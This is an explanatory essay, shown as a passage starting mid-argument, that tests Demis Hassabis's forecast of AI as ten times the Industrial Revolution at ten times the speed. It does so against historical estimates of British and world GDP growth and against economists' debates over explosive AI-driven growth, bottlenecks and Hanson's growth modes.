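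The table has no example of what Hassabis forecasts. He expects the change to reach the richest economies too, which have no one ahead of them to copy. He also expects it to be ten times as large, whereas every country in the table made the same gain per person as Britain, a single doubling. AI systems that can do research might supply the inventions that the richest economies can't copy, in which case the limits on catch-up growth wouldn't apply. But the speed of South Korea's industrialisation isn't evidence for or against AI being able to do that.

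### How it became a number about AI

The technologies in the 2015 excerpt are mostly smartphones, apps, social networks and online marketplaces, and AI isn't among them. Some later writers have applied the figure to AI. Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on learning technology, quotes an article in which McKinsey describes AI "as contributing to a transformation of society" ten times faster than the Industrial Revolution and at 300 times the scale.

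"Contributing to" is just about defensible, since technology was one of the four forces. But the 300 is a count of people in emerging markets divided by the population of Britain around 1700, and the ten is how much faster China and India doubled their incomes. Both countries had set that pace by 2012, a decade before the release of ChatGPT. A reader who sees these numbers in an article about AI will naturally assume that the 300 is an estimate of AI's effects.

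## How big was the Industrial Revolution, and how long did it last?

British GDP per person rose by a little over a quarter between 1760 and 1830, the years that economic historians call the classic Industrial Revolution. By 1860 it had risen by about two-thirds, and it is now roughly fourteen times its mid-18th-century level. Hassabis has not said which of these rises he means, so "ten times" could refer to very different amounts.

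The figures are also much less certain than modern GDP statistics. No government calculated GDP in the 18th century, so historians have reconstructed it from farm accounts, wage records and inventories of dead people's belongings. Since the early 1980s, they have cut their estimate of productivity growth in the early 19th century by more than three-quarters.

### Why the estimates fell

For about two decades the standard figures came from Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole, who published them in 1962. They estimated the country's money income in a few benchmark years and divided it by a price index to remove the effect of price changes. Any error in the index therefore causes an error in the growth estimate. If money income stays the same while prices fall by 20%, for example, real income rises by 25%. But if the index wrongly shows a 30% fall in prices, the estimated rise is 43%.

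The economic historian Nicholas Crafts spent much of his career revising these figures downwards. In *The Sources of British Economic Growth since the Industrial Revolution*, Crafts (2019) compares the old estimates with the new ones and attributes much of the gap to Deane and Cole's price index. In the old estimates for 1801 to 1830, output grew 2.7% a year and output per worker grew 1.3%. In the new ones, output grew 1.6% and output per hour worked grew 0.3%. Workers and hours grew at nearly the same rate, so almost all of the drop in productivity growth comes from slower output growth, not from the switch to hours.

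Crafts and Knick Harley made most of this revision in the 1980s and early 1990s. They also found a fault in the standard index of industrial production, which Walther Hoffmann had published in 1955. *British Economic Growth and the Business Cycle, 1700-1870* (Broadberry, Campbell and colleagues, 2011) explains that Hoffmann had data for industries that made up 56% of industrial output, and scaled all of them up to stand for the whole. These industries included cotton and iron, which grew much faster than the rest, so the two counted for nearly twice their true share. Crafts and Harley kept cotton and iron at their true share and scaled up only the slower industries.

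In an invented example, cotton and iron make up 20% of industry and grow 6% a year, while the other industries with data make up 36% and grow 1%. Hoffmann's method gives industrial growth of 2.8% a year, and Crafts and Harley's gives 2%. Over fifty years, output would quadruple at the first rate and rise 2.7-fold at the second.

Crafts (2014), in *Industrialization*, puts the growth of GDP per person at 0.4% a year from 1760 to 1800, 0.3% from 1800 to 1830 and 0.9% from 1830 to 1860. Compounding these rates gives a rise of 28% by 1830 and 68% by 1860. Total output grew by a factor of more than five over the century, but the population more than tripled, so measuring the Industrial Revolution by total GDP gives a much bigger number than measuring it by GDP per person.

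### A series built from farm records

Broadberry and his co-authors added up what each part of the economy produced every year, rather than starting with income as Deane and Cole had.

For crops, they multiplied the area sown by the yield per acre, then subtracted the seed and the grain that working animals ate. For meat, they multiplied the number of animals by the share that farmers slaughtered and the weight of meat on each. They tracked printing by the number of new English book titles, and government services by inflation-adjusted public spending. They weighted the parts by their value and combined them into one series.

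The result is close to Crafts and Harley's. Crafts cites a version of these estimates in which GDP per person rose 75%, from $1,710 in 1750 to $2,997 in 1850 (in dollars of 1990 purchasing power).

The agreement is somewhat less reassuring than it looks because Broadberry and colleagues reused many of the industrial series that Crafts and Harley had used, with very similar weights. For domestic and personal services, they assumed that output rose in line with population, which rules out any productivity gain there. Their farm estimates, a more independent check, match the earlier growth rate over 1700 to 1830 as a whole but put the slowdown in the early 19th century instead.

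Broadberry, Campbell and colleagues (2015) later extended the series back to the Middle Ages in *British Economic Growth, 1270–1870*. They found that GDP per person had already doubled between 1270 and 1700. This rise came before the first steam-powered factory and was proportionally about as large as the one between 1760 and 1870.

Crafts and Mills (2016), in *Six Centuries of British Economic Growth*, fitted trends to this series, extended to 1913, and allowed the growth rate to change at a few dates:

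| Period | Growth of GDP per person, per year | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1663 | 0.03% | 0.00–0.06% |
| 1663–1707 | 0.84% | 0.68–1.00% |
| 1707–1822 | 0.27% | 0.21–0.33% |
| 1822–1913 | 1.03% | 0.97–1.09% |

Most of the classic Industrial Revolution fell between 1707 and 1822, when growth per person was only a third as fast as in the late 17th century.

The confidence intervals are probably too narrow. Crafts and Mills chose the dates by eye, starting from Broadberry's account, and assumed the underlying data were reliable. When they used a smoothing method that doesn't require fixed dates, the standard errors were around 0.8 percentage points, too large to distinguish one period's growth from another's.

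These trends also fit a starting date of about 1700 for McKinsey's 154-year doubling, since a doubling that began then would have finished in about 1853. One that began in 1760 would have taken about 113 years.

### Productivity from wages and plague

In *When Did Growth Begin?* (2021), Paul Bouscasse, Emi Nakamura and Jón Steinsson estimate productivity in England from 1250 to 1870 without reconstructing GDP. They mainly use wages and population, which are among the best-recorded economic data for those centuries. Productivity here means total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour, land and equipment.

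Their method relies on the fact that England had a fixed amount of land. When more people worked it, each additional worker added less, and wages fell. The simplest version of their equation is:

log W = constant + log A − α log L

W is the real wage, L is the number of workers, A is productivity, and α measures how strongly a larger workforce pushes wages down. The Black Death of 1348 and later plagues cut the population in half, and real wages rose substantially. The plagues changed the number of workers without changing farming methods, so the economists could use them to estimate α. They then treated any wage rise that population changes could not explain as productivity growth.

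By 1630 the population had recovered, and England had almost the same wages and population as in 1300. Bouscasse and colleagues therefore conclude that productivity had hardly changed in between. During the 17th century, however, wages and population began to rise together. The researchers estimate that productivity growth was zero before 1600, about 2% a decade from 1600 to 1800, and 5% a decade from 1810 to 1860. At those rates, productivity rose by about 40% from 1760 to 1860.

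That is smaller than the 68% rise in GDP per person, but people can produce more when they have more equipment, even if productivity in this sense stays the same. Land also became less important to production once coal and steam provided energy that had come from woods and pasture. Bouscasse and colleagues attribute much of the faster growth of output to this shift. They estimate it from land rents, which rose only modestly after 1760 while labour and capital grew enormously.

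The same distinction helps reconcile their estimate of zero growth before 1600 with Broadberry's estimates of a richer medieval England. After the plague, each survivor had more land, so GDP per person could rise without better methods. Crafts and Mills estimate that the Black Death permanently raised GDP per person by 36%.

The disagreement with Gregory Clark, another economic historian, is harder to resolve. Clark calculated productivity from the prices of labour, land and capital, and in his series it was no higher in the mid-19th century than in the 15th. Bouscasse and colleagues find that it was 96% higher in 1850 than in 1500. Their result is more believable because Robert Allen's separate estimate for farming shows a rise of 162% over the same years, and Clark himself said the swings in his series would be inexplicable if they were real.

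Bouscasse and colleagues have revised their estimates, though. Their 2021 abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *When Did Growth Begin?* (2021), put growth at 4% a decade until 1810, followed by a rapid acceleration. Their 2023 draft put it at 3% a decade until 1760 and 6% after 1770, and the version published in 2025 starts from 2%. They also have to assume that employers paid workers the value of what the last worker added, which they admit is a strong assumption for pre-industrial England.

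### What steam added

Economists use growth accounting to divide the growth of output among its sources. The basic formula is:

growth of output = s × growth of capital + (1 − s) × growth of labour + growth of productivity

The weight s is the share of national income that goes to profits. Historians can estimate everything in the formula except productivity growth, so they calculate it as the remainder.

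By Crafts's figures, British output grew 1.62% a year from 1800 to 1830, while capital grew 1.59% and hours worked grew 1.33%. Profits took 40% of income, so capital contributed 0.4 × 1.59, or 0.64 percentage points, and labour contributed 0.6 × 1.33, or 0.80 points. That leaves just under 0.2 points for productivity, so Britain produced more in these years mainly because it had more people and equipment.

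*Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts, 2003) applies the same method to steam alone by treating steam engines as a separate type of capital. Their contribution is the growth of steam horsepower per worker, multiplied by steam engines' share of national income, plus the saving to the economy when steam power became cheaper.

From 1800 to 1830, horsepower per worker grew 3.9% a year, but steam engines earned only 0.4% of national income. Multiplying the two gives about 0.02 percentage points of growth a year. Crafts assumes no saving from cheaper power in this period, since a horsepower of steam in a Manchester mill cost about £20 a year in both 1800 and 1830.

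After 1830 he adds railways, which ran on steam:

| Period | Yearly growth in output per worker due to steam | Compounded over the period |
|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01% | 0.4% |
| 1800–1830 | 0.02% | 0.6% |
| 1830–1850 | 0.20% | 4.1% |
| 1850–1870 | 0.38% | 7.9% |
| 1870–1910 | 0.21% | 8.8% |

(Crafts later raised the yearly figures for the last two periods to 0.41% and 0.31%.) In total, steam raised output per worker by about 1% in the seventy years before 1830 and by about 12% in the forty years after. James Watt patented his improved engine in 1769, so its main effect on productivity came about 80 years later.

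Britain had too few steam engines for steam to matter much earlier. In 1800 its industry had 35,000 horsepower of steam and 120,000 of water. Steam power did not equal water power until 1830, but by 1870 it was about nine times as great. The early low-pressure engines also burned a lot of coal. Engineers eventually cut the coal needed for the same work to a fifteenth of the pre-Watt amount, but high-pressure engines did not become common until the second half of the 19th century.

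Crafts notes that these figures measure steam's share of the growth that occurred, not how much slower growth would have been without steam. They also leave out spillovers, such as gains from factories reorganising or moving once they had steady power. Crafts thinks these were negligible before 1850, because inventors had developed the main textile machines for other sources of power and canals already connected the industrial cities. Spillovers were probably larger later, which would make steam's effect even more concentrated after 1850.

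Although steam played a small role, Crafts (2004), in *Productivity Growth in the Industrial Revolution*, attributes the whole acceleration in output per worker to technological change, including the new machinery that embodied it. But textiles, metals and machine-making still employed only 13.4% of workers in 1851, so rapid progress in those industries could raise national output per worker only slowly.

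### Where to start and stop

The evidence supports several starting dates. Productivity began to grow around 1600 and GDP per person in the 1660s, while the faster growth of the 19th century began in the 1820s. The usual date of 1760 fits the inventions better than it fits any of these changes in growth.

The end is harder to date. In 1830 steam had barely begun to affect productivity, so stopping there leaves out most of what people associate with the Industrial Revolution. Stopping in 1860 or 1870 includes the railways and the spread of high-pressure steam, but growth didn't level off then, as it would have if the transition had been complete. British output per hour grew faster after the Second World War than at any time in the 19th century. One could reasonably treat the whole period since 1760 as a single transformation that is still going on.

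In Marginal Revolution's *The forthcoming rate of economic growth?*, Tyler Cowen summarises the economist Brad DeLong's view that the true industrial revolution began later, around 1870, and within fifty years had produced an entirely different world of electricity, consumer goods and fast travel.

World figures support DeLong if they cover the whole period since 1870. Ye, Tol and Wang (2026), in *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows*, calculate that world GDP per person grew 0.54% a year before the second industrial revolution and 1.20% a year during it, from about 1870 to 1914. They use data from the economic historian Angus Maddison, whose estimates imply that GDP per person rose only about 30% between 1820 and 1870, then nearly ninefold by 2008.

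The fifty years after 1870 look much less impressive on their own. World GDP per person grew 1.20% a year, faster than before, but rose by only about 70% before the First World War. In Britain, output per hour grew 1.06% a year between 1873 and 1913, about half as fast as in the previous two decades. Cowen called the numbers he had seen "mediocre" and trusted the visible changes in people's lives more, which GDP may not have captured.

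### The possible bases

The table compares the main choices. The average rise is size divided by duration, and the growth rate is the steady yearly percentage that would compound to the same total.

| Base | Duration (years) | Rise in GDP per person | Average rise per year (% of starting level) | Growth rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, 1760–1830 | 70 | 28% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Britain, 1760–1860 | 100 | 68% | 0.7% | 0.5% |
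| Britain, 1760–1870 | 110 | 94% | 0.9% | 0.6% |
| Britain, 1750–2008 | 258 | about 1,290% | 5.0% | 1.0% |
| World, 1820–1870 | 50 | 31% | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| World, 1870–1914 | 44 | 69% | 1.6% | 1.2% |
| World, 1870–2008 | 138 | about 770% | 5.6% | 1.6% |
| World, 1820–2008 | 188 | about 1,040% | 5.5% | 1.3% |

These are illustrative calculations from the estimates above. The first two rows use Crafts's growth rates, and the third uses Crafts and Mills's trends. The long British row compares Broadberry's level for 1750 with Maddison's for 2008. The world rows use Ye and colleagues' growth rates up to 1914 and Maddison's levels for the longer periods.

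The long rows stop in 2008 because Maddison's series does, but extending them to the present would change little for Britain, where output per hour grew only 0.07% a year from 2007 to 2016. Crafts's growth rates give a rough check on the long British row. They compound to about an eighteenfold rise in output per hour from 1760 to 2016, even without 1913–24 and 1937–50, for which he gives no rates. GDP per person rose less because people now work fewer hours.

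### Measuring the change in growth instead

Another way to avoid choosing an end date is to measure how much an industrial revolution raised the growth rate. Ye and colleagues do this to model how AI might affect the economy and the climate. They estimate that the first industrial revolution multiplied the growth rate by 2.5, the second by 2.24 and the third, the digital revolution since about 1970, by 2.08. Accordingly, in their scenario for AI as a new industrial revolution, growth in world GDP per person reaches 4.1% a year in 2100, compared with 1.8% without it.

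The similarity of these three numbers is weak evidence of a regularity, because they don't all measure the same thing. The 2.5 comes from Bouscasse and colleagues' estimate that English productivity growth rose from 2% to 5% a decade, while the other two compare growth in world GDP per person. The 2023 draft of the English estimates would have given 2 instead of 2.5.

The choice of baseline period matters even more. By Crafts and Mills's trend estimates, British growth per person after 1822 was 3.8 times its rate in the previous century, but only 1.2 times its rate in the late 17th century and more than 30 times its rate before that.

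The figure for the digital revolution is the least reliable. Ye and colleagues compare growth of 2.50% with an earlier rate of 1.20%. They give the same 1.20% for 1870 to 1914, so they seem to have given little weight to the boom of the 1950s and 1960s. In Britain, GDP growth fell from 3.36% a year in 1950–73 to 1.98% in 1973–95, so the digital revolution began there with slower growth than in the years just before it.

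Even with better data, this measure wouldn't work as the "size" in Hassabis's multiplication. It is already a rate, so multiplying it by a speed would count the speed twice.

### Is a century the right length?

In the table, the rise in GDP per person varies by a factor of about 46, from 28% to 1,290%. The duration varies by a factor of six and the average yearly rise by a factor of 14. The sizes therefore differ by more than the tenfold difference Hassabis expects between AI and the Industrial Revolution. Ten times the smallest rise would be 280%, less than a quarter of Britain's rise since 1750.

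Some of these bases are less natural than others, and few historians would call everything up to 2008 "the Industrial Revolution". Among the bases that cover Britain alone and end by 1870, the sizes differ by a factor of only 3.4, mostly because some include the decades after 1830.

A century is a defensible length on this narrower view. The period from 1760 to 1860 begins shortly before Watt's patent and ends after Britain had built its main railway lines and settled into growth of about 1% a year. The end date is a convention, since Crafts (2021), in *Understanding productivity growth in the industrial revolution*, describes a gradual acceleration rather than a sudden "take-off". But a hundred years is no less defensible than 70 or 110.

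However, the size has to come from the same period as the duration. Someone who says "a century" but pictures the difference between a Georgian village and a modern city is combining the second row's duration with the fourth row's size. That would make the average yearly rise about 13% of the starting level, whereas Britain's actual average since 1750 is 5%. If Hassabis means the whole rise to modern living standards, a tenth of the time is about 26 years. If he means the century he usually mentions, the Industrial Revolution made the average Briton about two-thirds richer, which is probably far less than most of his listeners imagine.

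## What growth would ten times the size in a decade require, and has growth ever jumped that much?

Achieving ten times the Industrial Revolution's gain in a decade would require growth of roughly 20% to 27% a year. If "ten times" instead means repeating the same proportional rise ten times, it would require 50% to 100% a year. Britain grew about 0.5% a year between 1760 and 1860, and no large economy has sustained much more than 10%.

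The calculations here are illustrations and use GDP per person, or income for short.

### Two ways to be ten times bigger

Suppose the Industrial Revolution doubled income in a century, which takes growth of about 0.7% a year. (Britain's actual rise between 1760 and 1860 was somewhat smaller.)

The absolute reading compares the amounts gained. Income went from 1 to 2 in the Industrial Revolution, a gain of 1, so AI has to bring a gain of 10. Income then rises from 1 to 11, which requires growth of 27% a year for ten years.

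Under the proportional reading, ten times the size means the same proportional rise repeated ten times. Ten doublings multiply income by 2^10, or 1,024. Fitting them into ten years would require income to double every year, which is 100% annual growth.

The United States produces roughly $90,000 per person a year. By the end of the decade, that would rise to about $1 million under the absolute reading and about $92 million under the proportional reading.

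"Ten times the impact" probably suggests the absolute reading to most people. But The Decoder's headline about ten industrial revolutions in a single decade points to the proportional one, because successive revolutions multiply. The second would double income again after the first had doubled it.

More generally, if the Industrial Revolution multiplied income by m, a transformation ten times the size would multiply income by 1 + 10(m − 1) on the absolute reading and by m^10 on the proportional reading. The table applies both formulas to three versions of the Industrial Revolution, which roughly span the estimates for Britain.

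| Industrial Revolution | Length of AI transition | Absolute reading | Proportional reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold in 100 years (0.4% a year) | 10 years | 6-fold, 20% a year | 58-fold, 50% a year |
| 2-fold in 100 years (0.7% a year) | 10 years | 11-fold, 27% a year | 1,024-fold, 100% a year |
| 15-fold in 250 years (1.1% a year) | 25 years | 141-fold, 22% a year | about 580 billion-fold, 195% a year |

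The last row counts the whole rise to modern living standards, so a tenth of the time is 25 years. On the proportional reading, the average American would by then be producing about $52 quadrillion a year, more than 400 times what the world produces now. Nobody can mean this, so anyone who counts the whole modern rise has to use the absolute reading.

The same sentence could therefore describe a sixfold rise or a 580-billion-fold rise. Even the two rows with a century and a decade give 6 and 1,024, which differ by a factor of about 170. The growth rates look much closer, but small differences in growth compound into enormous differences in income.

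Both readings also measure each gain relative to people's income when it began. Measuring gains in fixed pounds gives a much smaller forecast. British income is now about 14 times its mid-18th-century level. If the Industrial Revolution added 1 times that level, a gain ten times as large would raise income from 14 to 24 times it, making people about 70% richer. That would take growth of 5.5% a year for a decade. Hardly anyone would call that ten Industrial Revolutions, though, and Hassabis's talk of a world without scarcity suggests that he expects far more.

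### Which rate is a hundred times higher?

The hundredfold rate is a different quantity on each reading. The next table compares the AI transition's average rate with the Industrial Revolution's in three ways. "Gain per year" is the average yearly rise as a share of the starting income. "Doublings per year" is equivalent to economists' logarithmic growth rate, which is the logarithm of the factor by which income rose, divided by the number of years.

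| Industrial Revolution and reading | Gain per year | Doublings per year | Annual percentage growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold, absolute | 100 times | 44 times | 48 times |
| 1.5-fold, proportional | 1,130 times | 100 times | 123 times |
| 2-fold, absolute | 100 times | 35 times | 39 times |
| 2-fold, proportional | 10,230 times | 100 times | 144 times |
| 15-fold, absolute | 100 times | 18 times | 20 times |
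| 15-fold, proportional | 412 billion times | 100 times | 179 times |

Under the absolute reading, the gain per year is a hundred times as large, and under the proportional reading, there are a hundred times as many doublings per year. Neither reading makes annual percentage growth, the figure governments and newspapers report, a hundred times as high.

This makes it easy to test the wrong forecast, for example by multiplying growth of 0.7% a year by 100 and checking whether growth reaches 70% a year. Ten years of 70% growth would raise income about 200-fold, which matches neither the elevenfold rise nor the 1,024-fold one.

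The growth rates are also averages over the whole transition. On the absolute reading of a doubling, income could rise by the same amount every year, from 1 to 2, then to 3, and so on up to 11. Growth would then be 100% in the first year and 10% in the last.

On the proportional reading, each year of the AI transition brings as much proportional growth as a century at the Industrial Revolution's pace, whatever the starting estimate.

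### Where economists draw the line for explosive growth

Growth of 27% a year is close to a threshold that economists already argue about. In a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving, Tom Davidson examined whether AI could cause "explosive growth". Davidson defined this as growth of more than 30% a year in gross world product, the combined output of all countries. World output has grown about 3% a year since 1900.

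Ten years at 30% would multiply output by almost 14. So the elevenfold rise amounts to a decade just below Davidson's threshold, and the 1,024-fold rise is far above it. (Davidson counts total output, but population growth makes little difference at these speeds.)

Economists describe this as growth ten times as fast as today's, whereas Hassabis would call roughly the same decade a hundred times the Industrial Revolution. They differ because he compares it with a century when income grew by less than 1% a year, and he multiplies the speed of the change by its size. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, treat a tenfold acceleration as similar to what the Industrial Revolution did to global growth, so in their terms explosive growth would be one more Industrial Revolution.

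Davidson's case for it starts with ideas, which any number of people can use at once. An economy that doubles its workers and factories can double its output, and if it also has better ideas, output more than doubles. For most of history, more output fed more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again, so growth gradually sped up. This loop broke around 1880, when families in richer countries began having fewer children as incomes rose. Growth in output per person in the most advanced economies then settled at about 2% a year. AI systems that could replace human workers would restore the loop, because companies could spend their extra output on more of these systems.

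Erdil and Besiroglu show that this could happen even without new ideas. In one of their models, companies spend savings on machines and AI workers, which produce more output to save. The economy grows more than 30% a year if an AI worker costs less than:

s^(10/7) × $150,000

Here s is the share of output that people save. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that hardware to match a human brain costs about $15,000, so a saving rate of 20% would be enough. In the same model, the economy would double every year if the AI worker cost about a fifth as much. The weak point is the assumption that software can use the hardware as efficiently as a brain does and replace an average American worker.

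Davidson puts the chance of explosive growth by 2100 above 10% in the main text and at about 30% in the outline of an appendix. Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even, citing regulation and bottlenecks as major reasons for doubt. A forecaster could accept either estimate and still think it unlikely that a decade of such growth is about to start.

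Some published scenarios involve faster growth. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) models a scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, as growth of 30% a year from 2028. It also quotes his view that several doublings a year are quite possible, which would exceed even the 1,024-fold version of Hassabis's claim.

### A thousand times richer in 25 years

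The economist Benjamin Jones, in *Comments on “Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?”*, reviewed Davidson's report and judged growth of 30% very unlikely. He asked readers to consider what it would mean if it continued. Income would double every 2.5 years, so after 25 years people would be 1,000 times richer. (At exactly 30%, the rise is about 700-fold, because doubling takes slightly longer than 2.5 years.)

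Jones noted that American income is now about 100 times the level at which people starve, so a thousandfold rise in 25 years would repeat all of humanity's gains ten times over. He found that hard to imagine, given that the gains so far include airplanes, open-heart surgery and smartphones.

The "ten times" here uses the absolute reading. On the proportional reading, a thousandfold rise is only one and a half times as large as a hundredfold one, since it contains ten doublings rather than nearly seven. Jones's objection is still good, but it would sound less extreme if he had counted doublings.

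Davidson replied that ten years at 30% would involve about as much technological progress as the last hundred years, which is extreme but less so than Jones's 25 years. He also pointed out that much early progress went into feeding more people, not making each person richer. Jones accepted this and agreed that his choice of 25 years had been arbitrary. He found a limited period of 30% growth, such as a decade, more plausible. Hassabis's forecast covers a decade, so this concession is relevant to it, although Jones did not say he expected such growth.

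Davidson also suggested that the world economy could grow a hundredfold without much invention, through a form of catch-up growth in which everyone gets the lifestyle of people who already spend $1 million a year. Average world income was about $10,000, so this would take 18 years at 30% annual growth. Jones answered that poor countries have failed to adopt technologies that already exist, often because of corruption, conflict or weak property rights. He saw no account of how AI would fix these problems.

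### How much AI would have to do

The two also disagreed about bottlenecks, the tasks that hold back everything else. Jones gave the example of an Illinois farmer who harvested 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours with a single combine in 2018. Cheap corn has done little for GDP because farming has shrunk to a couple of percent of the economy, and people spend the money they save on things that are still slow and expensive to produce, such as medical care. Similarly, self-driving cars wouldn't get anyone across town much faster if there were more of them on the road.

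Suppose AI became infinitely productive at half of all tasks. Jones calculated that income would rise by only 50%. Davidson made it fourfold, using what he understood to be the standard estimate of how easily one task can substitute for another. In the usual formula, the rise is:

s^(1/ρ)

This time s is the share of tasks that AI can't do, and ρ is a negative number that measures substitution. The further ρ is below zero, the worse the bottlenecks. Davidson used −0.5, and Jones's answer implies about −1.7. *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* (Windows on Theory, 2025) describes a simplified version of a later Jones model, with a ρ between those two values. In that version, productivity can rise by at most a factor of 1/s.

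The formula also gives the share of tasks that AI would have to take over for Hassabis's forecast to come true:

| Estimate | Rise if AI does half of all tasks | Share of tasks needed for an 11-fold rise | Share needed for a 1,024-fold rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | 4-fold | 70% | 97% |
| Later Jones model, simplified | 2-fold | 91% | 99.9% |
| Jones in the exchange | 1.5-fold | 98% | 99.999% |

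These are lower limits, since no real AI will be infinitely productive. They show that the 1,024-fold rise requires AI to do more or less everything, but the elevenfold rise requires this only if the bottlenecks are as bad as Jones thought.

In his 2021 review, Jones also wrote that he did not see machine learning coming anywhere close to taking over general cognitive functions. That judgment has held up poorly, but his points about physical equipment, slow experiments and workers who resist losing their jobs have held up much better.

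### The case for each side

In *The Great Inflection?* (2023), the AI researcher Tamay Besiroglu and the economist Matt Clancy debated the same question. They set a slightly lower bar, which was growth of at least ten times the past century's annual rate for at least a decade. Income per person in the United States grew about 2% a year over that century, so the bar is about 20% a year, the same rate that the mildest row of the first table requires.

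Assuming that AI could do most or all of the tasks that humans do, Besiroglu gave explosive growth a 65% chance, and Clancy gave it 10% to 20%, mostly near the low end of the range. So even Clancy, the sceptic, thought there was some chance of a decade like the one Hassabis forecasts, provided that the Industrial Revolution counts as a 50% rise.

Clancy's main evidence was that growth had stayed near 2% through electricity, modern chemistry and computers. He used a simple model to explain why. If machines take over 1% of tasks each year and the displaced workers move to the remaining tasks, each of those tasks gains 1% more workers. But if inventions also become 1% harder to make each year, the two effects cancel and growth stays the same. Growth speeds up only if automation accelerates or reaches every task.

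Besiroglu expected growth to accelerate. Earlier machines automated small pieces of production, and firms had to reorganise around each one. An AI that could do anything a person can do would take over many tasks at once with less reorganisation. The computing power used to train AI had also been doubling about every six months, far faster than any workforce could grow. High prices for the remaining tasks would give investors a reason to automate those next.

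Clancy noted that high wages had always given investors that reason, yet growth had not sped up. He predicted "a billion little bottlenecks": crops take time to grow, drug trials take time to run, professions require licences, audiences like live performers, and rival advertisers would use AI mainly to cancel out each other's efforts. Besiroglu thought researchers could avoid some delays by running many experiments at once, such as by launching dozens of rocket designs together instead of one a year. Clancy called many of these replies speculative. That is fair, but his own list also consists of guesses about which obstacles will last.

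The historical record favours Clancy, but it contains no technology that could replace workers in general, so it can't show what would happen if one existed. Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti have since argued for the bottleneck view in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026). Its fastest scenario reaches 13% growth by 2040, according to Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), which forecasts at least 30%.

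At the end of the debate, Clancy proposed that they meet again once GDP per person had tripled. That would take about 55 years at 2% growth and less than five years at 27%.

### Foraging, farming and industry

Besiroglu and Davidson both argued that growth has jumped before. The economist Robin Hanson measured the jumps in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000). He fitted curves to estimates of world output over the last two million years and found that three "growth modes" described the estimates well. In each mode, output doubles at regular intervals until a faster mode takes over.

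| Growth mode | Years for world output to double | Speed compared with the previous mode |
|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 224,000 | |
| Farming | 909 | 246 times |
| Industry, in Hanson's preferred model | 6.3 | 144 times |
| Industry, as observed in the 20th century | about 15 | about 60 times |

World output took 19 years to double between 2000 and 2019, according to David Roodman's study for Open Philanthropy, which makes growth under industry about 48 times as fast as under farming. Hanson's preferred model puts the jump at more than a hundredfold, but that figure relies on a predicted doubling time of 6.3 years. The model treats the shift from farming to industry as unfinished in 2000 and has growth eventually reaching about 12% a year, which it hasn't done.

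Hanson's simpler model fits the data almost as well. It gives industry a doubling time of 15 years but needs an extra growth mode between 1730 and 1903, with a doubling time of 58 years. Growth therefore speeds up from the farming rate in two steps, about 15-fold and then about 4-fold. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, Hanson used the observed figure, describing industrial growth as about 60 times as fast as growth in the farming era.

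A jump of 48 to 144 times is larger than Hassabis's claim requires. He compares AI with the slow growth of the Industrial Revolution, but the jump would start from today's much faster growth. Going from today's doubling every 19 years to a doubling every year would be a 19-fold jump. Reaching 27% a year, which doubles output in just under three years, would be a jump of less than sevenfold.

The speed of the transition has less precedent. Farming took a few millennia to replace foraging, and industry took a few centuries to replace farming. Hanson notes that each change took much less time than output had previously taken to double. If that held again, the next change would take less than 15 to 20 years, so a decade would fit. This is probably the best historical argument for Hassabis's timetable, but it rests on two cases.

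Hanson's pattern also implies much faster growth than Hassabis predicts. If the next mode were faster by a similar factor, output would double every week or two. In IEEE Spectrum, Hanson gave a range of a week to a month, although dividing 15 years by his factors of 60 and 250 gives three months and three weeks. His shorter range would roughly follow from a starting doubling time of six years, which the economy never reached. Anyone who cites these jumps as a precedent for 27% growth should explain why the next one would be so much smaller.

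The model has a mixed forecasting record. When Hanson gave the simpler version only the data up to 1900, it predicted that output would rise 35-fold by 2000, and the actual rise was 37-fold. His preferred version predicted a 22-fold rise. But if each mode lasts until output has doubled as many times as it did in the previous ones, the next mode should have arrived by 1976 or 1996. Another way of counting the doublings moves the date to about 2070.

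Hal Finney (2004) raised a different problem in *Robin Hanson*, a mailing-list post that reprinted one of Hanson's essays. Hanson had argued elsewhere that the world economy takes a long time to absorb even a technology as useful as the computer, and that a single invention was unlikely to push it quickly into very fast growth. Finney asked how this fitted with a new growth mode that could go from barely noticeable to overwhelming in five years. Part of the answer in Hanson's essay is that machines able to do almost everything people do would remove the limit that population sets on growth, a limit that computers left in place. The essay doesn't explain why the world would absorb such machines so quickly.

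### What if the ancient numbers are wrong?

Nobody recorded Stone Age output, so Hanson's series relies on Brad DeLong, who estimated early output from population figures by assuming that income per person stayed near subsistence. The jump from foraging to farming therefore mostly measures how much faster the population grew. It provides little evidence about living standards, which the calculations for Hassabis measure.

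Jones's review shows how much the ratio depends on the growth rate before industry. If income per person grew 0.3% a year then, a rise to 3% is a tenfold jump. If it grew 0.03%, the jump is hundredfold, and if it didn't grow at all, the ratio is infinite. Jones thought it safer to say that growth had risen by about three percentage points, and nothing in history resembles a rise of 30 points.

Davidson asked Jones to imagine two economists in 1600. One says that growth has already risen tenfold, from 0.03% to 0.3%, so it could do so again. The other replies that the ratio depends on shaky data and that growth of 3% would be absurd, because the economy would double every 25 years. The first economist turned out to be right, but Davidson chose the year with hindsight. An economist who made the same argument in 1900, when growth had reached 3%, would have said it could reach 30%, and it hasn't.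 Davidson uses the story only as a reason not to dismiss fast growth because it sounds crazy, not as proof that it will happen.

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Ben Garfinkel (2020) tested an influential claim by the economist Michael Kremer that growth sped up steadily as the world economy got larger, from the beginnings of farming until the 20th century. Extending that trend leads to infinite growth early in this century. Garfinkel found that most of the premodern data were extremely unreliable. As far as he could tell, Kremer's figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC came from one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. The data fitted a single step up in growth around the Industrial Revolution at least as well as a long acceleration.

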